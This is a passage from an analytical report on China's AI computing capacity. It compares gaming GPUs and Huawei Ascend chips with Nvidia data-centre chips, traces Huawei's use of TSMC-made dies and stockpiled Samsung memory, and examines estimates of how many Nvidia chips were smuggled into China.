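| A100 | 80 | 2,000 | 312 | 600 | $1.79 | 0.63 |
| H200 | 141 | 4,800 | 989.5 | 900 | $4.00 | 0.89 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 1,800 | 209.5 | 128 | $0.31 | 2.43 |

The RTX 5090 is 2.7 times better value than the H200, but the comparison mixes two kinds of price. The H200's $4.00 an hour is a public rental rate, which includes the owner's profit. Nvidia's licence terms have kept the RTX 5090 off the public rental market, so the team spread its own hardware and electricity costs over five years. An H200 would match the gaming card if it cost $1.46 an hour, or about $64,000 over five years. An H200 normally sells for about $30,000, so someone who bought one at that price would probably pay less than $64,000 in total,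 even with electricity and a share of the server. The gaming card is therefore better value mainly for people who would otherwise have to rent an H200 or pay a grey-market premium for one.

The result also depends on the price of RTX 5090s. The team's estimate works out to 720,000 yuan for an eight-card server and its electricity over five years. Peddie mentions illegal sales of the RTX 5090 at 91,999 yuan (about $13,500) each. At that price, the eight cards alone would cost about 736,000 yuan.

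#### What 73% utilisation means

With 24 cards running, each RTX 5090 performed 238 trillion operations a second. The team calls this about 73% utilisation, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 38% to 43% that Meta reported for Llama 3, because the two percentages are based on different maximum speeds.

When a chip multiplies low-precision numbers, it has to add up the results, and training usually needs a more precise format for the sum. Nvidia limits its gaming cards to half speed when they keep the sum in 32 bits. Luo, Cui and colleagues measured utilisation against this reduced speed. They also allowed for the mix of number formats, since 72% of the work used 8-bit numbers and the rest used 16-bit numbers. The resulting ceiling is 327 trillion operations a second:

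1 / (0.72/419 + 0.28/209.5) = 327

This is a sensible way to measure how well the software uses the card with Nvidia's limit in place. The same result is about 36% of the speed the card could reach without the limit.

At 40% utilisation, Meta's H100s each performed about 396 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and an RTX 5090 in the small cluster performed 60% as many operations. With 96 cards, the speed per card fell to 192 trillion operations a second, or 48% of an H100's. This comparison makes the gaming cards look better than they are, because most of their work used the faster 8-bit format and Meta was coordinating 16,384 chips.

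Puro-2B is also tiny by current standards. Training it took about 1.7 × 10^22 operations, and training Llama 3's largest model took more than 2,000 times as many.

### How software made gaming cards competitive

A few years ago, gaming cards looked almost useless for training. In *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a server with eight RTX 4090 gaming cards to one with eight A800s, the version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. They reported that the A800 was more than 50 times faster in most cases when training a model with 7 billion parameters.

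Their own tables show smaller gaps. When both servers used the same method and the smallest possible batch of data, the A800 was between 1.5 and 42 times faster. The largest gaps came from a method that divides the model's data among the cards, which must then send each other parameters for every layer. Each card processed only one passage of about 350 tokens (words or word fragments) between exchanges, so it spent most of its time waiting.

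Larger batches gave the cards more work per exchange. When each server used its fastest setup, excluding a 4-bit method that can stop a model from learning properly, the A800 was about 7.8 times as fast.

By 2026 better software had removed most of this gap for fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose). *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) again compared eight RTX 4090s with eight A800s, using five models with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. For every model, the gaming cards running the new RoundPipe software reached at least 76% of the speed of the best existing systems on the A800s.

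RoundPipe keeps the model in the server's ordinary memory and sends a few layers at a time to whichever card is free. Earlier systems tied each part of the model to one card, so cards with less work had to wait for cards with more. RoundPipe also sends the next layers while the cards are still calculating. In the team's tests, the cards spent less than 1% of the running time waiting for communication.

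The RTX 4090 server cost $2.32 an hour and the A800 server $8.16. At 76% of the speed, the gaming cards do the same work for about 37% of the money:

(2.32 / 8.16) / 0.76 = 0.37

RoundPipe can also speed up A800s, by up to 1.47 times. Even compared with A800s running at that full speedup, the gaming cards would cost only about 55% as much for the same work.

The method needs about 20 bytes of ordinary memory per parameter, so the test server's 800 gigabytes would run out at around 40 billion parameters. For the 235-billion-parameter model, the team used LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. All the tests used a single server. Luo, Gao and colleagues describe how RoundPipe could work across several, but did not test this.

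### What slow links cost

Data-centre chips like the H100 exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. The RTX 4090 and 5090 lack NVLink and must use PCIe, the ordinary connection between a card and the rest of the computer.

Suppose that every chip has a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. After each step, the chips must add up their gradients, the corrections that each of them has calculated for the parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 140 gigabytes. In the usual method, each chip passes on nearly this amount once to form the totals and again to distribute them. With N chips, each one sends

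2 × (N − 1)/N × 140 GB ≈ 280 GB

per step when N is large. This takes about 4.4 seconds over PCIe at 64 gigabytes a second, the limit in one direction for an RTX 5090. Over an H100's NVLink, at 450 gigabytes a second, it takes 0.6 seconds.

In practice, links run slower than their maximum speed. Nvidia's driver stops gaming cards from sending data directly to each other, so the data passes through the server's main memory. Luo, Cui and colleagues modified the driver to allow direct transfers. This roughly doubled the speed, but eight cards exchanging data together still reached only 27 gigabytes a second. At that speed, the 280 gigabytes would take about 10 seconds.

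A 10-second exchange matters less the longer the cards calculate between exchanges. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. In the 96-card stage of the Puro-2B run, each card's share of a batch averaged about 65,000 tokens. With a 70-billion-parameter model, a card performing 200 trillion operations a second would need about 140 seconds for that share, and the exchange would add 7%. For Llama 3, Meta used batches of about 16 million tokens, or roughly 1,000 per chip. With that share, the same card would calculate for two seconds and then spend ten on the exchange.

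Operators can't avoid this simply by giving every card more data, because a model learns less from each token once the batches get too large. Each card in a bigger cluster therefore usually does less work between exchanges.

#### Splitting the model

In practice, a 70-billion-parameter model would not fit on one card. At 16 bytes of working data per parameter, it needs 1,120 gigabytes, the memory of 35 RTX 5090s. The operator could divide the layers among 40 cards. Each card would then exchange gradients only for its own layers, and only with the cards that hold the same layers in other groups of 40. This reduces the gradients each card exchanges from 280 gigabytes to 7, which would take about a third of a second at the 20 gigabytes a second that the Puro-2B team measured across three servers.

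The assembly line has its own cost, because the last card has nothing to do until the first piece of work reaches it. In a simple schedule, the idle share of the time is

(S − 1) / (M + S − 1)

where S is the number of stages and M is the number of pieces of work in the batch. With 40 stages and 400 pieces, the cards are idle 9% of the time. With 40 pieces, they are idle 49% of the time.

This limits the size of the cluster. A batch of 16 million tokens contains about 4,000 passages of 4,096 tokens, enough to give 400 passages each to ten groups of 40 cards. With 4,000 cards instead of 400, each group gets only 40 passages and the cards sit idle half the time. More complicated schedules reduce the waste, but gaming cards still need more stages than H100s because each card holds less.

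Owners of H100s can also divide each layer among the eight chips in a server, which shortens the pipeline. The chips must then exchange results several times within every layer. This is practical over NVLink but very slow over PCIe, so the Puro-2B team avoided this method.

#### Overlapping communication with calculation

A card can also send the gradients for the model's last layers while it calculates those for earlier layers, because training calculates gradients from the last layer backwards. If the two activities overlap perfectly, a step takes as long as the slower one. The 10-second exchange then adds no time to a step with 140 seconds of calculation, but a step with only two seconds of calculation still takes ten seconds.

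### Which jobs suit the cards

Gaming cards work best for inference with models that fit on one card. An RTX 5090 can read a 14-gigabyte model from memory about 128 times a second, and an H100 about 240 times, so the gaming card gives a single user roughly half the speed. The RTX 5090 also uses about 50% more electricity per unit of memory bandwidth, but a buyer who cannot get an H100 at a normal price may accept that. Larger models need several cards, and eight RTX 5090s have 256 gigabytes of memory in total, compared with 640 in an ordinary H100 server.

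Universities and small companies can also use these cards for fine-tuning and training small models. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a tender in which Shanghai Maritime University wanted ten RTX 4090s and two A800s for the remote control of container terminals. For buyers like this, the controls on data-centre chips are more of a nuisance than a barrier, as long as they can find genuine cards among the counterfeit RTX 4090s.

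Large Chinese technology companies have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards for AI, according to industry insiders cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. Many of their newer orders are for the export-compliant RTX Pro 5500, a desktop card that Nvidia released in September 2026.

ByteDance and others have found that they can train AI models by connecting large numbers of these desktop cards, according to three people cited in Liu's *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training*. 정 (2026) reports in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* ("China secures Nvidia PC GPUs in bulk, avoiding US rules") that the early tests involved small models, and that the cards use more power and cost more to run than data-centre chips. This fits the Tsinghua results.

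정 reports that Chinese orders for the RTX Pro 5500 have passed 10 million, while Nvidia plans to make 6 million over the next one or two years. For now, Nvidia can fill only about 1% of $70 billion in Chinese orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*. That is about 64,000 cards at the expected price of $11,000. A desktop card that complies with the American limit can have at most 0.3 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so those cards would add at most about 19,000 H100e. If all 6 million eventually reached China, they could add up to 1.8 million H100e, though much of that would be unusable in a single large training run.

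The cards perform worst at frontier training. At the per-card speed of the 96-card Puro-2B cluster, matching the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3 would take about 34,000 RTX 5090s, and the chips would use 70% more electricity. In practice it would take many more cards, because the speed per card had already fallen by a fifth between 24 and 96 cards. Each of the 126 layers in Llama 3's largest version also needs about 51 gigabytes of working data, more than an RTX 5090 can hold. The operator would have to spread each layer's data over several cards or keep part of it in the servers' ordinary memory, and either would put still more traffic on the slow links.

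## Huawei's Ascend chips and the dies obtained from TSMC

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Huawei sends engineers to help its large customers, support that owners of smuggled servers and rebuilt gaming cards don't get. Yet many Ascend chips contain foreign parts that Huawei obtained despite American controls or stockpiled before they took effect.

An AI chip is a package of several components. One or more logic dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside them, and a packaging company joins the parts. Huawei can therefore design a chip and sell it as its own while other companies make the most difficult parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Notebookcheck.

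### The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. Its factories use American equipment, so American rules bar it from making chips for Huawei without a licence. In autumn 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, the 910C's predecessor, and found a die made by TSMC. The die matched a chip that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025).

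Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and alerted the American and Taiwanese authorities. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made with 7-nanometre or more advanced processes to China, and in January 2025 the department put Sophgo on its trade blacklist.

Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the number at nearly 3 million, and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put it at more than 2.9 million.

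A 910B contains one of these dies and a 910C contains two. Each die has about 0.38 times the 16-bit speed of an H100. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's chips survive packaging, so 2.9 million dies would provide

2.9 million × 0.8 × 0.38 = 0.88 million H100e

and 2 million would provide about 0.6 million. A single customer of TSMC may therefore have supplied Huawei with as much computing power as the whole smuggling trade brought in through 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 660,000 H100e.

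The dies were also very cheap. Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million, or about $170 per die. The $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment held at most 28,000 H100e. Those servers were ready to use, while a die still needs memory, packaging and a server. Even so, the price difference is large enough that checking a chip factory's customers is at least as important as checking a server maker's.

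#### The investigation and the new rules

In April 2025, two people familiar with the American investigation told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so Epoch AI's figure of $500 million for those transactions would allow a fine of $1 billion. A fine of that size would be rare. The hard-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei.

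No penalty has become public. In its 2025 annual report, TSMC says only that it has been cooperating with the authorities' requests for information since October 2024. It argues that a chip manufacturer has limited knowledge of where its customers' products end up and may be unable to verify a design's performance by itself. Heim responds that this design was plainly for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China.

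In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out customer checks for chip factories and packaging companies. Designers needed a licence to buy advanced dies unless they had been vetted. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce a related Biden-era rule on AI chip exports, which left it unclear whether the factory checks still applied to designers outside China. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, was still asking BIS to settle the matter, according to the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026).

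BIS tightened the rules that November. According to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026), chip factories can no longer rely on a customer's own figures for a design's performance. The rule also covers the decade-old 16- and 14-nanometre processes, so it threatens supplies of ordinary chips for phones, televisions and cars. Closing the gap Sophgo used has therefore burdened many companies that have nothing to do with AI.

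### The Samsung memory stockpile

Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the dies. On 2 December 2024, the United States announced controls on HBM exports to China, with full compliance required by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent 7 million stacks of HBM to China in that month. Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks in all, and other sources brought the total to 13 million. Samsung had struggled to sell this memory to Western chip companies, and its Chinese customers passed it on to Huawei.

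A 910C uses eight 16-gigabyte stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips. The stacks that arrived during the month's notice were enough for 875,000. Unlike Sophgo's orders, these shipments took advantage of the delay before the rule took effect.

Some HBM kept arriving after the ban. Patel and colleagues allege that two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied it attached to non-working chips. Epoch AI tries to estimate the quantity by treating unusual increases in the distributors' revenue as HBM sales at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result "highly speculative" because the increases could have other causes.

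### The Ascend against Nvidia's chips

The Ascend 950, Huawei's chip for 2026, comes in two versions that use the same dies. The 950DT has faster memory than the 950PR.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link bandwidth in one direction (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 128 | 3,200 | 400 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 128 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 96 or 144 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
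| H100 | 1.0 | 80 | 3,350 | 450 |
| B300 | 2.3–2.5 | 288 | 8,000 | 900 |

The 910C has a higher H100e figure than the newer Ascend 950 because the two figures use different number formats. The H100e is defined by an 8-bit format that the 910C does not natively support, so Epoch AI compares the 910C with the H100 at 16 bits. In 8-bit work, the 910C would deliver at most 0.38 of an H100, less than the 950 does. Totals for China's computing power that count each 910C as 0.76 H100e are therefore too high for some workloads.

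The 910C draws about 700 watts, the same as an H100, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). At that power, it uses about 30% more electricity per 16-bit operation than an H100 and nearly twice as much as a B300.

The 950DT looks much better for inference than its arithmetic speed suggests. It can read a 70-gigabyte model from memory about 57 times a second, compared with 48 times for an H100 and only 23 for the 950PR. The 950PR suits the first stage of inference, called prefill, in which the chip processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. The next stage, decoding, produces the answer one fragment at a time and needs the 950DT's faster memory.

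Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 does 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar. That advantage disappears once a Chinese buyer has to pay more than 3.4 times the normal price for a B300. Asking prices for servers in stock in Shenzhen passed that point in September 2026. At November's prices, which were at least 5.5 times normal, the 950DT on paper does about 1.6 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar as the B300, if the buyer can get one for $20,000 and use it well.

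### Joining weak chips into large systems

Huawei compensates for its chips' low speed by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 cabinets, and any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. The system has more than twice the memory of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 cabinet and about 1.6 times its peak speed at 16-bit precision.

Huawei's system uses about three times as much power as Nvidia's to run 1.6 times as fast. At 700 watts each, its 384 Ascend chips draw about 270 kilowatts, while the 72 chips in Nvidia's cabinet draw about 86. These figures exclude the optical equipment that connects Huawei's cabinets.

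More chips also mean more failures. If each chip failed as often as the H100s in Meta's Llama 3 training run, a CloudMatrix would stop about every five and a half days and an NVL72 about once a month. Optical links add more parts that can fail.

Huawei planned to ship a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, in the last quarter of 2026. It links 8,192 chips, with the fastest connections between neighbouring chips. Data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Huawei's figure of 1,000 gigabytes a second is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, so it doesn't show how much reaches a chip at the other end. With Nvidia's cabinets, by contrast, each chip's link speed drops from 900 to 100 gigabytes a second once the data leaves the cabinet.

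Mixture-of-experts models suit Huawei's design. Such a model contains many specialised parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each fragment of text. The operator can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so that each chip holds and runs only a few. According to Huawei, 96% of the messages between the chips are then only two bytes long. With messages this short, how quickly a chip can send and receive them matters more than the capacity of its links.

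Matching the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3 would take four of these SuperPoDs, or about 32,800 chips. With Meta's failure rate per chip, the job would stop every 93 minutes. The formula for lost time, with one minute to save and five to restart, gives

√(2/93) + 5/93 = 0.20

compared with 0.13 for the H100s. Failures alone would then cost Huawei's customer only about 8% more of the cluster's work. If Ascends fail twice as often as H100s, the loss rises to 32%. Huawei has not published the failure rates or the network measurements that would settle how well these systems perform.

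### Training on Ascend chips

The best-known attempt to train a leading model on Ascend chips failed. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them in 2025 but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Patel and colleagues also report that Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

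Epoch AI attributes such problems largely to CANN, Huawei's software for programming the chips. Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA, is more than a decade older and has far more users, who have found and reported its faults. Developers complain that CANN is poorly documented and often crashes, which is most damaging in a large training run.

Other training efforts have succeeded. The Chinese company iFlytek reportedly trained its Spark 3.5 language model entirely on Chinese hardware by January 2024, and a reasoning model a year later. Huawei has trained language models on several thousand Ascends. In January 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu said it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend chips. None of these is a leading language model trained on tens of thousands of Ascends, so they do not contradict DeepSeek's experience.

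Well-tuned software can use the chips efficiently on smaller jobs. *TurboGR* (2026) reports training recommendation models, the kind that choose videos for a user, on Ascend 910Bs. Utilisation was 39% for a model with about 200 million parameters, in the same range as Meta's 38% to 43% for Llama 3. It was 25% for a different design with 84 million parameters and below 1% for a tiny one, because the chips had too little work to do.

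Published utilisation figures for Ascend chips need careful reading, as do those for gaming cards. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), which presents training software for one of Huawei's linked systems, calculates utilisation using a peak of about 353 trillion operations a second per processor. If "processor" means one of the 910C's two dies, the theoretical peak is 376 trillion, and using the lower figure makes utilisation look about 7% higher.

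### Inference on Ascend chips

There is better evidence that Huawei's chips work for inference than for training. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to run trained models on Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman. DeepSeek found in tests that the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance, not far below the 76% implied by the specifications.

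Getting a large model to run correctly on Ascend chips can take a lot of work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910s, one to grade other models' answers to tens of thousands of questions and the other to answer questions about images. Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of Huawei's inference software. One of the faults corrupted the model's output without causing a crash when the model was split between two groups of chips.

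Yu had to leave off several features meant to speed up the system because they gave wrong results or crashed. Hardware errors also occasionally killed the program under sustained load, so Yu needed a watchdog to restart it. Both versions eventually worked. The image model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures, at least as high as its score in its original software.

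This working deployment shows that one small team could get correct results from a large modern model on Huawei's hardware. It wasn't a speed test, so we can't infer from it how many Nvidia chips the 16 Ascends replaced. A company that runs the same model on thousands of servers has to fix each fault only once, while a laboratory that tries a new model design every month may keep running into new ones.

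Ascend chips can also do scientific work. *SMC-AI* (2026) describes simulations of atoms on clusters of Ascend 910s as well as on Nvidia chips. The first American rule was partly a response to concerns about this general kind of scientific computing.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would together have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% on the estimates most favourable to Huawei.

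The table divides Huawei's output by the source of its memory. The last column multiplies Epoch AI's chip numbers by the speeds given earlier.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

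About 40% of the computing power comes from chips with foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year. Chips with Chinese HBM account for only about 14%.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 because China could produce enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000. Their estimate of Chinese HBM production was about right. But they had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, and half of Huawei's output now uses it. The HBM controls have therefore reduced the quality of Huawei's chips more than their number.

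Manufacturing is a further limit. SMIC, China's leading chip factory company, makes dies for Huawei, and in 2025 its reported yield, the share of dies that work, was below 50%. TSMC's was about 90%. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread at random,

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, the yield would be 18% for a die the size of the 910C's, about 665 square millimetres, and 35% for a 400-square-millimetre die, as in the 950. Real yields should be higher, because a designer can switch off a faulty part of a large die and sell the rest. The calculation still explains why Huawei made its new dies smaller, because it gets about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, though each chip is weaker than it could have been.

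SMIC's best process also fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Patel and colleagues still thought SMIC could make millions of Ascend dies a year, and that memory was the tighter limit.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had capacity for 5,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a month at the end of 2025 and may have capacity for 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, will make the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100s in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

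The shortage also limits what Huawei can build for itself. Its data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### Do the controls slow Chinese chipmaking?

Critics say the controls have given Huawei customers it could not have won otherwise. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, and in May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its share at 50%. More customers bring in money for factories and find faults in CANN, Huawei's software for its Ascend chips. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make CANN competitive, although Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost none in 2022.

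Patel and colleagues argue that the controls have worked. They estimate that with enough memory for all the dies China could make, Huawei would have produced more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000. But this comparison removes only the limit on memory. If Chinese companies could also buy Nvidia's best chips freely, many of them would, and Huawei might not find buyers for that many 910Cs.

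Much of the disagreement comes from treating the controls as one policy. The ban on selling Nvidia's chips raises demand for Ascends, while the restrictions on HBM, chipmaking machines and TSMC's services limit how many Huawei can supply. As long as HBM is scarce, Huawei cannot make many more chips in the same year to meet the extra demand, though that demand can help pay for factories that open later. Consistent with this, Chinese officials asked for looser controls on HBM in the 2025 trade talks, but not for more access to TSMC or advanced chipmaking machines.

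The restrictions on supply have also had gaps. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, have often followed new American controls six months late or not at all, and Chinese companies have used the time to stockpile machines.

Selling more Nvidia chips to China would also probably do little to hold Huawei back. China limited imports of the H20 and the H200 even after the United States had allowed their sale. It had named hardware as a weakness in its national AI plan of 2017, five years before the first American rule on AI chips. Huawei would probably have had a protected home market without the American ban, though the ban may have made that market larger and brought it sooner.

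If the extra demand does speed up Chinese chipmaking, most of the effect will come late in the decade. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times its output in 2026, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

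## How much computing power has been smuggled in total

Smugglers leave no records comparable to the data on factory capacity and memory supplies that analysts use to estimate Huawei's output. The most detailed attempt to count smuggled chips is an April 2026 study by Epoch AI. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

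Each smuggled chip has to be diverted from its lawful route outside China, then sold or handed to its final user inside China. Epoch estimated the total separately at each stage. Court cases and press investigations provide most of the evidence on diversion, and reporters' contacts with Chinese dealers provide most of the evidence on resale. Some chips probably appear in both estimates, so Epoch averaged the two instead of adding them.

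### Known cases of diversion

Epoch's list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Most of that comes from two cases. Epoch attributes 80,000 chips (141,000 H100e) to the Supermicro scheme and counts 50,000 chips (111,000 H100e) as missing from Megaspeed. The other ten cases, which range from a college student with six A100s to a company called Aperia with about 10,000 chips, add 28,000 H100e.

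Some of these chips may never have reached China. Prosecutors explicitly say that $510 million worth of Supermicro servers got there, but they also say that Company-1, the front company, had nowhere to put most of what it bought. Epoch therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. For Megaspeed, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips did.

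Epoch then subtracts about a fifth from the list's total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, and divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has become known. Its median estimate of that rate is 24.5%.

The middle of each range gives a rough version of the calculation. Supermicro contributes 106,000 H100e, Megaspeed 55,000 and the other cases 28,000, which makes 189,000:

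189,000 × 0.8 / 0.245 = 617,000

Epoch used a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total and repeats this many times to produce a range of results. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### Why the detection rate matters so much

The table repeats the rough calculation with different detection rates and leaves everything else unchanged.

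| Share of smuggling detected | Estimated total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,510,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Varying the detection rate alone produces almost all of Epoch's interval, while moving the accuracy of the allegations across its full range, from 61% to 94%, changes the total by a factor of only 1.5. Epoch's main text gives the range for the detection rate as 10% to 80%, but a note gives it as 10% to 60%.

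Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch used research on other offences, which suggests that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smugglers also have to falsify business records. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can use those records to find earlier shipments, so they may detect far more smuggling than they intercept.

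A rate of 25% means that for every chip in a known case, three others went undetected. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 85% of the 189,000 H100e in known cases, so the undetected chips would have to come from several more schemes of that size or a huge number of small ones. Large schemes are probably easier to detect, since few companies can supply thousands of servers and the shipments show up in customs data. If so, the share of chips detected is higher than the share of cases detected, and the true total is lower than Epoch's median.

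On the other hand, investigations take a long time to become public. Servers allegedly moved through Company-1 in 2024 and 2025, but the allegations became public only in March 2026. Prosecutors brought the $300 million case against a Californian man that autumn, after Epoch had finished its list.

The method also handles new cases poorly. If Epoch added a case to its list without changing the detection rate, each extra H100e would raise the estimated total by about 3.3 H100e (0.8 / 0.245). But the discovery of an old shipment may only mean that the authorities have now found a larger share of the smuggled chips, not that smugglers moved more of them.

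### A second estimate from Chinese sellers

Epoch estimated resale by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024, and between 20 and 200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer counts.

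Sales per seller are much harder to estimate. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. Epoch's usual range for one seller is 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For the months of 2025 when the United States blocked the H20, Epoch allowed for even larger sellers, because the Anhui company had sold nearly $400 million worth of servers in that period.

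Some buyers arrange their own imports and never deal with a reseller. Epoch assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find. The middle of each range, on a multiplicative scale, is 75 sellers with 1,570 chips each, which gives for 2024

75 × 1,570 / 0.82 = 144,000 chips

A few very large sellers could make the real number much higher than this. Epoch's resale estimate for the two years combined has a median of about 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

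Epoch calculated the combined median of 660,000 by averaging the individual simulation results from the two estimates. A weighted average of the two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, would be below 615,000, because Epoch gave more weight to the diversion estimate, which has the lower median. The combined median is higher because both sets of results include a few very large totals, and averaging individual results spreads the influence of those totals over more of the results.

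Averaging the two estimates also narrowed the interval, perhaps by too much. Averaging helps cancel independent errors, but these estimates share some of their evidence. Five of the twelve cases on the diversion list also appear on the resale list, and both lists depend heavily on what American and British newspapers chose to investigate.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier estimate for 2024 alone. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, genuine cloud companies buy large lots directly from server makers and send some of the chips on to China.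 The later suspicions about Megaspeed closely fit the second route.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stocks implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers may have been advertising the same servers, as brokers in Shenzhen seem to have done in 2026.

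In spring 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that a total of 452,000 H100e had been smuggled. It used CNAS's figure for 2024 and its own simulation for 2025.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | H100e, 2025 | H100e through 2025 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 | 103,000 | – | – |
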